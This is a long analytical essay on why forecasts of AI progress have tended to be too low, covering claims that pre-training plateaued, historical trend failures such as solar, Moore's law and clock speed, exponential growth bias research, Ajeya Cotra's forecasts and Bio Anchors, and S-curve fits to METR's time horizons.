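The reports about pre-training were largely accurate. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, to a mild reception, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. But "plateaued" was too strong a word, because models without reasoning training have since improved on the ECI only about a quarter more slowly than the leading models did before April 2024.

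The wider conclusion was wrong. OpenAI announced o3 about a month later, and the top ECI score kept rising at its new, faster pace. OpenAI had released the first reasoning models two months before the slowdown reports, so anyone predicting a general halt could have known that a second method existed. But nobody outside the companies could know how much progress it would bring.

### GPT-5 and "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

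Many users were disappointed when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in *GPT-5*. In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, an article for *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest case that progress had stalled. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it. In his analogy, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had turned a sedan into a sports car. Since then, he argued, companies had been tuning existing cars, which improved test scores in programming and mathematics but not abilities in general.

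Newport was therefore making a prediction about capability, since he thought pre-training had faltered and its replacement was too narrow to make up for it. If the critics were right, he wrote, the next few years would bring "steady but gradual advances". Understanding AI's *Is GPT-5 a phenomenal success* also raised the possibility that reasoning models were reaching diminishing returns, because there had been no big jump for six months. Sam Altman took the opposite view at the launch, saying that the scaling laws "absolutely still hold", according to IEEE Spectrum.

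Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from its name, which led people to compare the step with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though OpenAI had released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* called GPT-5 a consolidation of these earlier advances and said it had never been realistic to expect another leap of that size. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 7.3 points higher than o1, which was released eight months earlier. Progress over that period was therefore far from stalled, at a rate of 11 points a year, slightly below the trend.

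Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked on AlphaGo Zero, replied to such claims in "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", a September 2025 post on his website. He compared the mood to that of the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people still treated the disease as remote even though case numbers were doubling steadily. He argued that people see a model make silly mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job, although a few years earlier it could not have attempted the job. He extended METR's trend and predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

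Schrittwieser's prediction came true months early on METR's 50% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours by February, though that estimate is very uncertain. The prediction failed on the 80% horizon, where even the Mythos preview reached only about three hours. Few employers would say that someone works independently for a full day if the work fails half the time, so the prediction came true only in a weak sense. Schrittwieser also works for a company that gains if people believe him, though that doesn't affect the measurements.

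The only numerical forecast in Newport's article is about the size of the generative AI market. The technology analyst Ed Zitron told Newport that it was a $50 billion market, and Marcus said $50 billion or perhaps $100 billion. Neither man said when the market would reach its full size. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone were taking in about $30 billion a year, and another year of equally fast growth would bring them to about $145 billion, well above even Marcus's higher figure.

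### How a claim about a method becomes a claim about progress

Carey, Lohn and Musser, and Sutskever each said that one source of progress was running out. Carey's calculation was right, as was Lohn and Musser's, and Sutskever was right that pre-training was yielding less. Sparks and Newport inferred that progress as a whole would slow, but it didn't.

At any given time, one method usually produces most of the visible gains, so when it falters, progress as a whole seems to falter too. Its replacement, if there is one, still looks small. In November 2024, for example, GPT-4's successors had years of investment behind them, while the alternative was a reasoning model that had been out for eight weeks.

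Progress does sometimes stop when a method fails, because nothing replaces it. Evidence that a method is failing doesn't show whether another will replace it, so a forecaster also has to look at the alternatives.

### Solar panels, birth rates and Moore's law

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases outside AI in which forecasters kept expecting a trend to flatten. For years, the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that new solar installations would level off or even dip. Instead, they grew from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to roughly 400 in 2023, doubling about every three years. The agency describes its main projections as what would follow from governments' existing policies, not as forecasts. But governments kept adding policies and panels kept getting cheaper, so the projections were repeatedly too low.

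United Nations demographers made a similar error about countries with falling birth rates, repeatedly projecting that the decline would soon ease. Birth rates can't fall below zero, so the decline had to level off eventually, but for years the demographers expected this too early. Astral Codex Ten notes that South Korea's decline may now have stopped. It also describes a third case, from early 2026, in which researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons just before a new model far exceeded the curve.

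People have wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law so often that Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, joked that the number of people predicting its death doubles every two years. In the 1970s and 1980s, many engineers expected that chip makers would be unable to print features much smaller than a micrometre, because the wavelength of the light they used seemed too long. Chip makers switched to light of shorter wavelengths and learned to print features smaller than the wavelength itself.

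Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. The doubling time over those 51 years is

51 / log₂(80 × 10^9 / 2,300) ≈ 2.0 years

which is the textbook rate. The H100 is also about 70 times larger in area, however. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. Marcus's remark in 2022 that Moore's law had arguably begun to slow a decade earlier is therefore compatible with a transistor count that never left the trend.

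### Air speed and clock speed

Other trends did stop, including the rise in the official air speed record. A British Gloster Meteor set the record at 975 km/h in 1945, and by 1965 it stood at 3,331 km/h. An American SR-71 spy plane raised it only 6% further, to 3,530 km/h, in 1976, and that record still stands. Astral Codex Ten describes the earlier climb as a series of three or four technologies, from propellers to jets, each of which engineers improved until it reached its limit and something better replaced it, which has not happened since the SR-71.

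The next step was hard because friction with the air heats an aircraft severely at such speeds, but it was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, had flown at more than 7,000 km/h in 1967. The larger problem was that nobody wanted to pay for it. Satellites took over much of the spying, and supersonic passenger flights were expensive and so noisy that the United States banned them over land.

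Growth in processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, stopped more abruptly. Intel's Pentium ran at 60 megahertz in 1993 and its Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling about every two years. Intel then cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, whereas the old trend would have increased the speed nearly a thousandfold.

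The cause was heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

voltage² × clock speed

For decades, engineers could lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, so chips got faster without getting much hotter. By about 2004, transistors were so small that lowering the voltage further made them leak too much current when switched off. Because engineers could no longer lower the voltage, raising the clock speed produced proportionally more heat.

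Computers kept getting faster after clock speeds leveled off. Chip makers put several processors on each chip, and graphics chips, the kind used to train AlexNet, eventually had thousands of simple units working in parallel. Someone who correctly predicted in 2003 that clock speeds were about to level off would still have been badly wrong to conclude that computers were nearly as fast as they would ever be.

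### Could anyone have told the difference at the time?

Some people did predict that clock speeds would stop rising. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that, if chips kept developing as they had, their heat per square centimetre would match that of a nuclear reactor within about five years. This limit was close, and engineers could measure it. Yet Intel was then selling the Pentium 4 as a design that would eventually reach 10 gigahertz, and it did not act on the warning for three years, even though it had the best information.

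A limit that forecasters can calculate is better evidence than a feeling that growth has gone on long enough. Carey, Lohn and Musser had such a limit, but the solar projections weren't based on one, since the world was nowhere near running out of sunlight, land or buyers. Forecasts based on calculated limits have also been wrong. The engineers who worried about the wavelength of light relied on real physics, and the forecasters who counted the remaining text in 2022 used real data, but other people found ways around both limits.

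The two groups differ more clearly in their economics. Each doubling of the solar industry made panels cheaper, which brought in customers for the next doubling. With aircraft, each increase in speed cost more than the last and attracted fewer buyers. An observer in 1970 could have seen the problem with aircraft without understanding engines. Training compute resembles aircraft because each new generation of models costs several times as much as the one before, but it also resembles solar panels because revenue has grown almost as fast as costs.

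How narrowly people define the quantity also matters. Clock speed was one way to make computers faster, and pre-training was one way to improve models. A quantity tied to a single technique can stop growing when that technique fails, even if other techniques keep a broader quantity growing.

### Are the famous failures a fair sample?

Astral Codex Ten presents its cases as a "Hall of Fame" of mistaken predictions, so they can't show how often people are wrong when they predict that progress is about to stop. People remember the solar projections because they were so wrong for so long, but hardly anyone remembers who correctly predicted that the SR-71's record would be hard to beat.

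Forecasts that extended a trend have also been badly wrong. In 1960 three scientists fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Annual population growth peaked at about 2% later that decade and has been slowing ever since. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had about 100.

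A warning of this kind about AI also proved correct. At a conference in 1984, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank told companies that enthusiasm for expert systems was excessive and would end in disappointment. Three years later, the market for the specialised computers that ran these systems collapsed, and funding fell sharply. Minsky's predictions in 1967 had been far too optimistic.

A fair test would need a list of trends drawn up before the outcomes were known. The 2022 forecasting tournament, where extending the trend beat the typical participant, comes closest, but its results so far can't show how often trends last for ten years or more.

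## Why forecasts have been too low

Most scored forecasts of benchmark results have been too low, and most predictions that AI was about to stall have been premature. This may be because forecasters can't picture compounding, use old growth rates, make small errors that grow over long periods, judge tasks by how hard they look, or count on limits that later move. Or there may be little to explain, because people remember surprises and forget the forecasts that came true.

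### Do people fail to grasp compounding?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth, an error they call exponential growth bias. In the best-known experiment, published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria presented a quantity that multiplied by e, or about 2.7, each year from 1970, and asked people to predict its value for 1979. The correct continuation was

e^10 ≈ 22,000

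Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave answers below half the correct value, and two thirds gave answers below a tenth of it.

When people extrapolate exponential growth, they multiply by a constant factor, but the factor is much too small, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978). If the true yearly factor is e^b, people behave as if it were about e^(βb), with β usually below 0.2. Even with β at 0.2, they would continue a series that grows 2.7-fold a year as if it grew 1.2-fold. They would expect less than threefold growth over five years, when the series would actually grow 148-fold. Giving people more data points did not improve their estimates.

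In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that people misjudged exponential trends in both numbers and graphs, but considerably less when the quantity was falling. About a quarter of the people who saw decreasing numbers extended them correctly. A chart of falling error rates might therefore mislead readers less than a chart of rising capability, though nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

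Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and criticises researchers for citing it for decades without checking it. But the bias also appears in experiments with other designs. In a study described by the economics website Econlib (2009), people estimated how much an economy growing 5% a year would grow in total over 25 years. About 90% guessed below the correct answer of 239%, though experts erred less.

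The way growth is described also affects how much people underestimate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked people how many cases of a disease a country with 974 cases would have after 30 days. The correct answer was about 13,000. When people read that cases grew by 9% a day, their median answer was 5,000, and 65% of them guessed too low. When they read the equivalent doubling time, about eight days, the median was 15,000, and 41% guessed too low.

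Kucharski suggests that people think linearly because so much of daily life is linear. For example, running a bath for twice as long uses twice as much water. This way of thinking may be learned, since some Amazonian villagers and young American children space numbers on a line by ratio, with 1 as far from 2 as 4 is from 8. The American children stop doing this by second grade.

These experiments are a poor model of how specialists forecast AI. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. A logarithmic axis and mathematical knowledge both reduced the error. Data on AI are noisy, but specialists usually plot them on a logarithmic axis and know how to read it. A logarithmic axis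 can still mislead people in the wrong context, as can a linear one, according to *The exponential growth bias in graphs*.

Specialists can calculate exponential growth instead of guessing, which helps more than knowing that people tend to underestimate it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele found that people who knew that others underestimate exponential growth still underestimated it themselves. People are also poor judges of when they need help with the arithmetic. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019), Cordes, Foltice and Langer offered to sell participants such help, and the amount participants would pay had little to do with how much it would help them.

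A short reminder can reduce the error, however. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases between 17 and 23 March of that year. The guesses curved upwards more among participants who had first been told that cases were doubling every three days. People who have seen a chart of METR's time horizons have had a similar reminder.

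The forecasters' own explanations also suggest that they understood that growth compounds. Many respondents to AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 expected AI revenue to grow "2-3× per year", according to Epoch AI, but that factor was too small. Exponential growth bias is a more plausible explanation for the general public's forecasts. The public's median forecast for when METR's 80% time horizon would reach eight hours was 2037, seven years later than the experts', although the public may also have known less about recent progress.

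### A growth rate from the wrong years

Ajeya Cotra came third among the roughly 400 people in that survey, so she understands exponential growth. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would have reported by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that the result would be below about 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low. She explains how she arrived at it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

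The record in January was about 5 hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every T days, then a year later it is

5 hours × 2^(365/T)

METR's data gave several values for T, depending on which years one used. Cotra later noticed that she had counted from the start of January, although Claude Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November. The last column below corrects for this.

| Years behind the rate | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Counting from 24 November |
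|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra assumed two doublings a year, a rule of thumb she took from the longest series, and got 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her median implies a doubling every 5.3 months, which is between the long-run pace and the recent one. At the rate since 2024, the result would have been above her 80th percentile.

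METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February. Even at the slowest rate in the table, that would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December. Cotra doesn't take the estimate literally, because it is so noisy. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once, and four of them on all six attempts. She now guesses that the horizon will pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though METR may not have tasks long enough to check. To get there, the horizon would have to double roughly every three and a half months, as it did in 2025.

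Cotra also gives a reason why progress may not follow any past rate. Several people can divide up a month-long project, though they can't usefully share an hour of debugging. If agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could split larger projects among themselves, their measured horizon would rise sharply. She expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

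Other forecasters also assumed slow rates of progress. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, had in effect extended METR's average rate since 2019. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR data that included Claude Opus 4.6. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The forecasters were reacting to many of the same models, so these revisions are not independent confirmations.

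Cotra concludes that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone. A longer average is slow to reflect a change of pace, but relying on such a short period is generally risky because its growth may be a temporary burst. Anyone who did so for training compute in 2018 would have extended the 3.4-month doubling time just as it was ending.

Forecasts based on recent growth can also be too low. OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled in 2024, so respondents who extended AI revenue at "2-3× per year" were using a recent rate. Even with the correct starting figure, that rate would have produced a forecast well below actual revenue. Using growth from other past years would not have helped much, because growth sped up.

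### Small errors over many years

A wrong growth rate causes a larger error the further a forecaster extends it. The clearest case is Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, written at Open Philanthropy, which became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra used several comparisons with biology (the "anchors") to estimate how much compute it would take to train AGI. She then projected the growth of effective compute to find when it would reach that amount. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

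Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* goes through the report with later data, drawing on a 2025 analysis by John Crox of a related model. Cotra had effective compute growing 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI's later estimates imply 10.7 times. After five years, the two rates give

3.6^5 ≈ 600

10.7^5 ≈ 140,000

a gap of about 230 times. In the later estimate, the 10.7 is made up of 3.6-fold growth in training compute and a 3.0-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. By coincidence, Epoch AI's figure for compute alone is the same as Cotra's figure for both together.

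Efficiency accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra assumed that it would grow about 30% a year, against 200% in the later estimate. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which she left out. Two years before ChatGPT, she was close on the other two inputs, the price of compute and companies' willingness to spend.

Her efficiency figure came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She also had a summary of older work on six other areas, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than these studies had found, at 30% a year, which corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months. She had two reasons. Researchers couldn't aim directly at an AGI that didn't exist yet, as they could at a narrow benchmark, and AGI might also require separate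 advances in vision, language and movement.

Both reasons were sensible, but they pushed the estimate in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was an easy target, and efficiency has grown faster for harder ones. Cotra acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Using the AlexNet rate unchanged would have reduced the five-year gap from a factor of about 230 to about 60, so her adjustment widened the gap but wasn't its main cause.

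At the time, critics concentrated on the anchors, which are easier to mock. One of them, at 10^45 FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation in animal brains during evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. But even a large error in an anchor matters less than an error in the growth rate. Suppose AGI needed 10^12 times the effective compute of 2020. The wait would be

at 3.6 times a year: 12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

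at 10.7 times a year: 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

Making the requirement ten times larger adds only 1.8 years to the first figure and one year to the second. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the model's dates. Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into the related model and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

The better critics examined the growth rates the model assumed. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two poorly researched numbers. He mainly criticized its treatment of Moore's law, but mentioned algorithmic efficiency as another example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, pointed out that Cotra had used single values where she should have used ranges. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters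 now expect. With ranges, a formal test of which inputs mattered most might have identified efficiency before its importance became clear from later events.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, just as no amount of extrapolation in 1900 would have led to the aeroplane. He also argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, somebody would find a faster route first. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right to expect earlier dates, but deep learning itself turned out to be faster, and no new paradigm has appeared so far. Reasoning models could count as the shift he had in mind, but Epoch AI's illustration implies that the new training was worth about 1.4 years of growth in compute, which is too little to explain an error of two decades.

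A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure more or less settled Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had used a higher efficiency figure, she might have adjusted another input to keep the date respectable. Someone, apparently Scott Alexander, replied that she had almost no room to do so, because only one relevant study existed and her other inputs were about right. The commenter answered that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher efficiency figure. So she did have some room, but that doesn't show that she used it to please anyone, and people also suspect AI forecasters of having motives for choosing early dates.

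The verdict that Bio Anchors was "twenty years too late" is provisional, because AGI hasn't arrived and the verdict only compares one forecast with newer ones. The 10.7 figure also depends on the efficiency estimate, which is very uncertain. With the slower rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, the five-year gap shrinks from about 230 times to 9 times.

Compounding explains why long-range forecasts can miss by so much, but not why they miss on the low side, since an error in the other direction would have grown just as fast. Cotra's forecasts were low because she was cautious in choosing the numbers, and both times this led her to expect slower progress. In 2020 she adjusted a measured rate downwards, and in 2026 she adjusted a slow rate upwards by too little.

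### Judging a task by how hard it looks

Some forecasters look at a benchmark's questions and judge whether a machine could answer them, rather than extending a rate of progress. The problems in MATH looked so hard to Jacob Steinhardt that he was surprised by how high the Hypermind crowd's long-range forecast was, but even that forecast proved too low.

The reasons people gave in AI Digest's survey are better evidence, because Epoch AI could compare a few dozen of them with the results. Respondents who based their forecasts on difficulty guessed too low on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, and they made a similar mistake about weapons. Many argued that a model would struggle to devise a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's criteria for the higher risk rating by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and the respondents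 underestimated progress on this.

Forecasts for RE-Bench, a set of research tasks on which a human expert scores 1, allow a rough comparison of forecasting methods. The actual score was 1.13. Respondents who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. Those who forecast lower scores mostly gave no real argument, and one called the number a naive guess. Those who forecast higher scores tended to reason about the tasks, for example that companies would train for them and that results came back quickly. A few forecast more than 1.82, the average of the maximum scores on the seven tasks, apparently without checking whether there was a maximum.

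Low scores also make a benchmark look further from being solved than it is. On the S-curve that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, a model's progress is proportional to the change in

ln(score / (1 − score))

By this measure, going from 0.5% to 7% takes about as much progress as going from 7% to 50%, though on a chart of scores only the second looks like a breakthrough. Someone who reads a few problems and sees that models fail 93% of them will naturally think the benchmark is years from being solved. This pattern fits the size of the jump on MATH, where the record had been about 7%. But it can't explain why the Hypermind crowd nearly ruled out such a jump, since LAMBADA scores had already risen the same way.

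### Limits that move

Forecasters who predicted that progress would stop usually named a limit, such as money, the supply of text or the returns to pre-training. These limits were often real, but people responded to them. Investors pay for a larger model when the last one sells well, developers look for substitutes when a source of data runs short, and researchers try other training methods when one yields less. A forecaster who treats the limit as fixed will predict a stop too early.

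Training budgets that looked like the limit in one year have so far become affordable soon afterwards, because OpenAI's revenue has grown almost as fast as the cost of training. The 2022 forecast of a text shortage also underestimated the supply, because it left out filtered web pages and repeated use of the same text.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey for 2025 was open, which created a small natural experiment on new methods. On FrontierMath, early respondents' forecasts were far too low and late respondents' were somewhat too high. Both groups had the same question and deadline, so most of the difference probably comes from knowing what the new method could do. The early group could not have learned about o3 by extending the old trend more carefully.

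Moving limits don't explain every low forecast. In Bio Anchors, Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend, but her date was still about two decades later than today's typical estimates. Some forecasts for the next few months have also been too low, even though investors often have too little time to respond in that period.

The explanation is also too easy to apply in hindsight, because one can say that the limit moved if a trend continues and that it held if the trend stops. It helps forecasters only if they can tell beforehand whether people will have the means and a reason to push the limit back. When the limit is money, forecasters can partly test this by checking whether revenue keeps up with costs, but they have no comparable test for whether researchers will find a new method.

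### Are surprises just easier to remember?

These explanations apply only if forecasts really have been too low. A sceptic could object that people rarely write about forecasts that came true, and that researchers design benchmarks to be just out of reach, so scores were bound to rise.

We can test the first point by looking only at questions chosen before the results were known, such as those in AI Digest's survey. Its benchmark forecasts were mostly close and missed in both directions, which is only weak evidence of bias, but its revenue forecast was far too low. So memory probably makes the record look more one-sided than it is, at least for recent forecasts by people who follow AI closely.

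Memory can't explain the low forecasts in the 2022 tournament, because its organisers also chose their questions in advance. Bad luck could explain the experts' forecasts, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the superforecasters'. All four AI questions depended on how fast language models improved, so unexpectedly fast progress could have made all four forecasts too low. Even so, the chance of all four events happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. Superforecasters gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, so by their own forecasts the chance of all four was at most 2.3%. For the experts, the limit was 8.6%.

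Benchmark design explains why scores rise, but not why forecasters failed to expect the rise. Anyone forecasting MATH in 2021 could know that it was new, that models did badly on it and that models had improved quickly on earlier benchmarks. Some respondents to the 2025 survey applied this reasoning to SWE-bench Verified. They argued that companies were training for it and that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb, and their forecasts were about 7 points too high. Forecasters should therefore account for how benchmarks are chosen, but they can overestimate its effect.

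### What the overestimates rule out

A good explanation should also account for the forecasts that were too high, and exponential growth bias does not. The bias should make people underestimate anything that compounds, yet the Metaculus crowd overestimated growth in the power of supercomputers, and the superforecasters who underestimated AI progress greatly overestimated carbon capture.

A forecast that uses a growth rate from the wrong years will be too low if growth is speeding up, as with time horizons, and too high if growth is slowing down, as with training compute after 2018. Compounding enlarges the error in both cases. The late respondents on FrontierMath may have made a similar mistake by assuming that progress would continue at the pace of the jump from o3.

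Judging a task by its appearance can also make forecasts too low or too high. Steinhardt underestimated progress on competition problems because they are hard for people. Geoffrey Hinton overestimated progress in radiology because medical scans are well suited to neural networks, and because he treated reading scans as a radiologist's whole job.

Forecasters also misjudged limits when their forecasts were too high, but in those cases they left limits out. For example, a hospital has to decide who is responsible for a diagnosis, and voters have worries besides technology. Developers can spend money to raise a benchmark score, but they can't so easily change how a hospital works or what the public cares about. This would explain why forecasts were mostly too low for benchmarks and too high for consequences, with revenue as the main exception.

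Epoch AI's simpler explanation for the poor forecasts of AI's effects is that forecasters had less good data to extend. They could look up earlier scores for RE-Bench. For public concern, they had a figure of about 0.4%, and many seem to have picked a round number somewhat above it.

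## How long an exponential trend can be expected to last

Forecasters who understand why earlier predictions were wrong still need a way to estimate when a trend will end. They can use the shape of the data, the age of the trend, or the causes of the growth, but for AI these approaches give very different answers. They also need to define what counts as an end. The air speed record stopped rising altogether, while training compute kept growing exponentially after 2018, but at a slower rate.

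### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. Theirs is the S-curve that Astral Codex Ten included in its collection of mistaken predictions. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, took the 50% time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

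h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁ × d + δ₂)))

Here h is a model's horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two numbers set the steepness of the curve and the date of its inflection point. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had put the inflection point far in the future.

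A curve of this kind levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. METR measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The fitted ceiling must therefore be around four hours.

The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The unit must be minutes squared, because the square roots are 5.2 and 18.4, which can't be hours when every model in the data had a horizon under three hours. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve, so its error of about 5 minutes, against 18 for the exponential, is weaker evidence than it looks.

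Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4 is off by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the total, while a 10% error in GPT-5's horizon adds 188. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes and then scored both curves in minutes. Their curve also has three adjustable numbers, while METR's has two.

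Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve on the same data they had fitted it to. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show that a plateau deserved consideration too. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In its abstract, they also call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

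Later models were far above the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and had a horizon of about 5 hours. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end was above a ceiling of four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the Mythos preview at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours is the longest horizon METR trusts its current tasks to measure.

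METR (2026) had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but most of its earlier estimates held up, so the new tasks are unlikely to explain such a large miss. The later results rule out this S-curve, but one with a much higher ceiling is still possible because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes both no gain over Claude Opus 4.5 and a thirteenfold gain.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates each model's time horizon without using its release date, so the method doesn't assume exponential growth. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential, but they found that multiplying the horizon by a given factor is not equally hard at every length. A bend in the chart could therefore come from the scale rather than from a change in the pace of progress.

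### Why fitted S-curves bend too soon

Ge and colleagues' result fits a known bias. According to *Sigmoids behaving badly*, when an S-curve is fitted to early data, the estimated inflection point tends to fall close to the date of the forecast, and the estimated ceiling tends to be about twice the current level. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the epidemic reached its real inflection point.

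The reason is clearest if the equation for an S-curve includes a separate brake, H:

rate of change of y = k × H(y) × y

H is 1 while y is small and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The logistic curve assumes that H falls steadily from the start, but in practice H may stay at 1 until y is halfway to its ceiling. Growth is then exactly exponential up to that point, and even unlimited, error-free data from that period would contain no information about the ceiling. For example, a company with spare electricity notices no limit until it has used up its grid connection.

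Predictions of "peak oil" show how persistent the bias can be. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasts also put the world peak only a few years away, but production kept rising. Oil is finite and forecasters had long production records, so its peak should have been easier to predict than the end of a trend in AI. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 similarly predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the real total was at least ten times as high.

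Independent knowledge of the process makes it easier to estimate where a trend will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* simulated an S-curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five noisy points before the inflection point. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, though single trials varied much more. Without such knowledge, the paper recommends treating an estimated ceiling as a minimum. Interpreted this way, METR's data up to November 2025 implied that horizons would reach at least four hours, which was correct but of little use to anyone planning for 2030.

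S-curves are most trustworthy when the ceiling is known independently of the data being fitted. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so it makes sense to fit an S-curve to them. Time horizons have no known maximum, so the estimated date of their inflection point depends almost entirely on a guess about the ceiling.

### One S-curve after another

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, in which a language model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning, each following its own S-curve. When they fitted this model to METR's data, the inflection point for basic ability fell on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Their simpler model, fitted to the same data, had a single inflection point in June 2025, which shows how much the date depends on the choice of model.

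The detailed model and METR's exponential gave similar projections for dates up to about July 2026, and both were too low. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to just under 7 hours by that July. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February.

The paper's theorem covers any number of methods whose effects multiply:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

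Here x is time, k is the number of methods, and σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. The inflection points are α apart. Ge and colleagues prove that f grows exponentially at first, that its growth rate falls as each method levels off, and that it plateaus after the last one.

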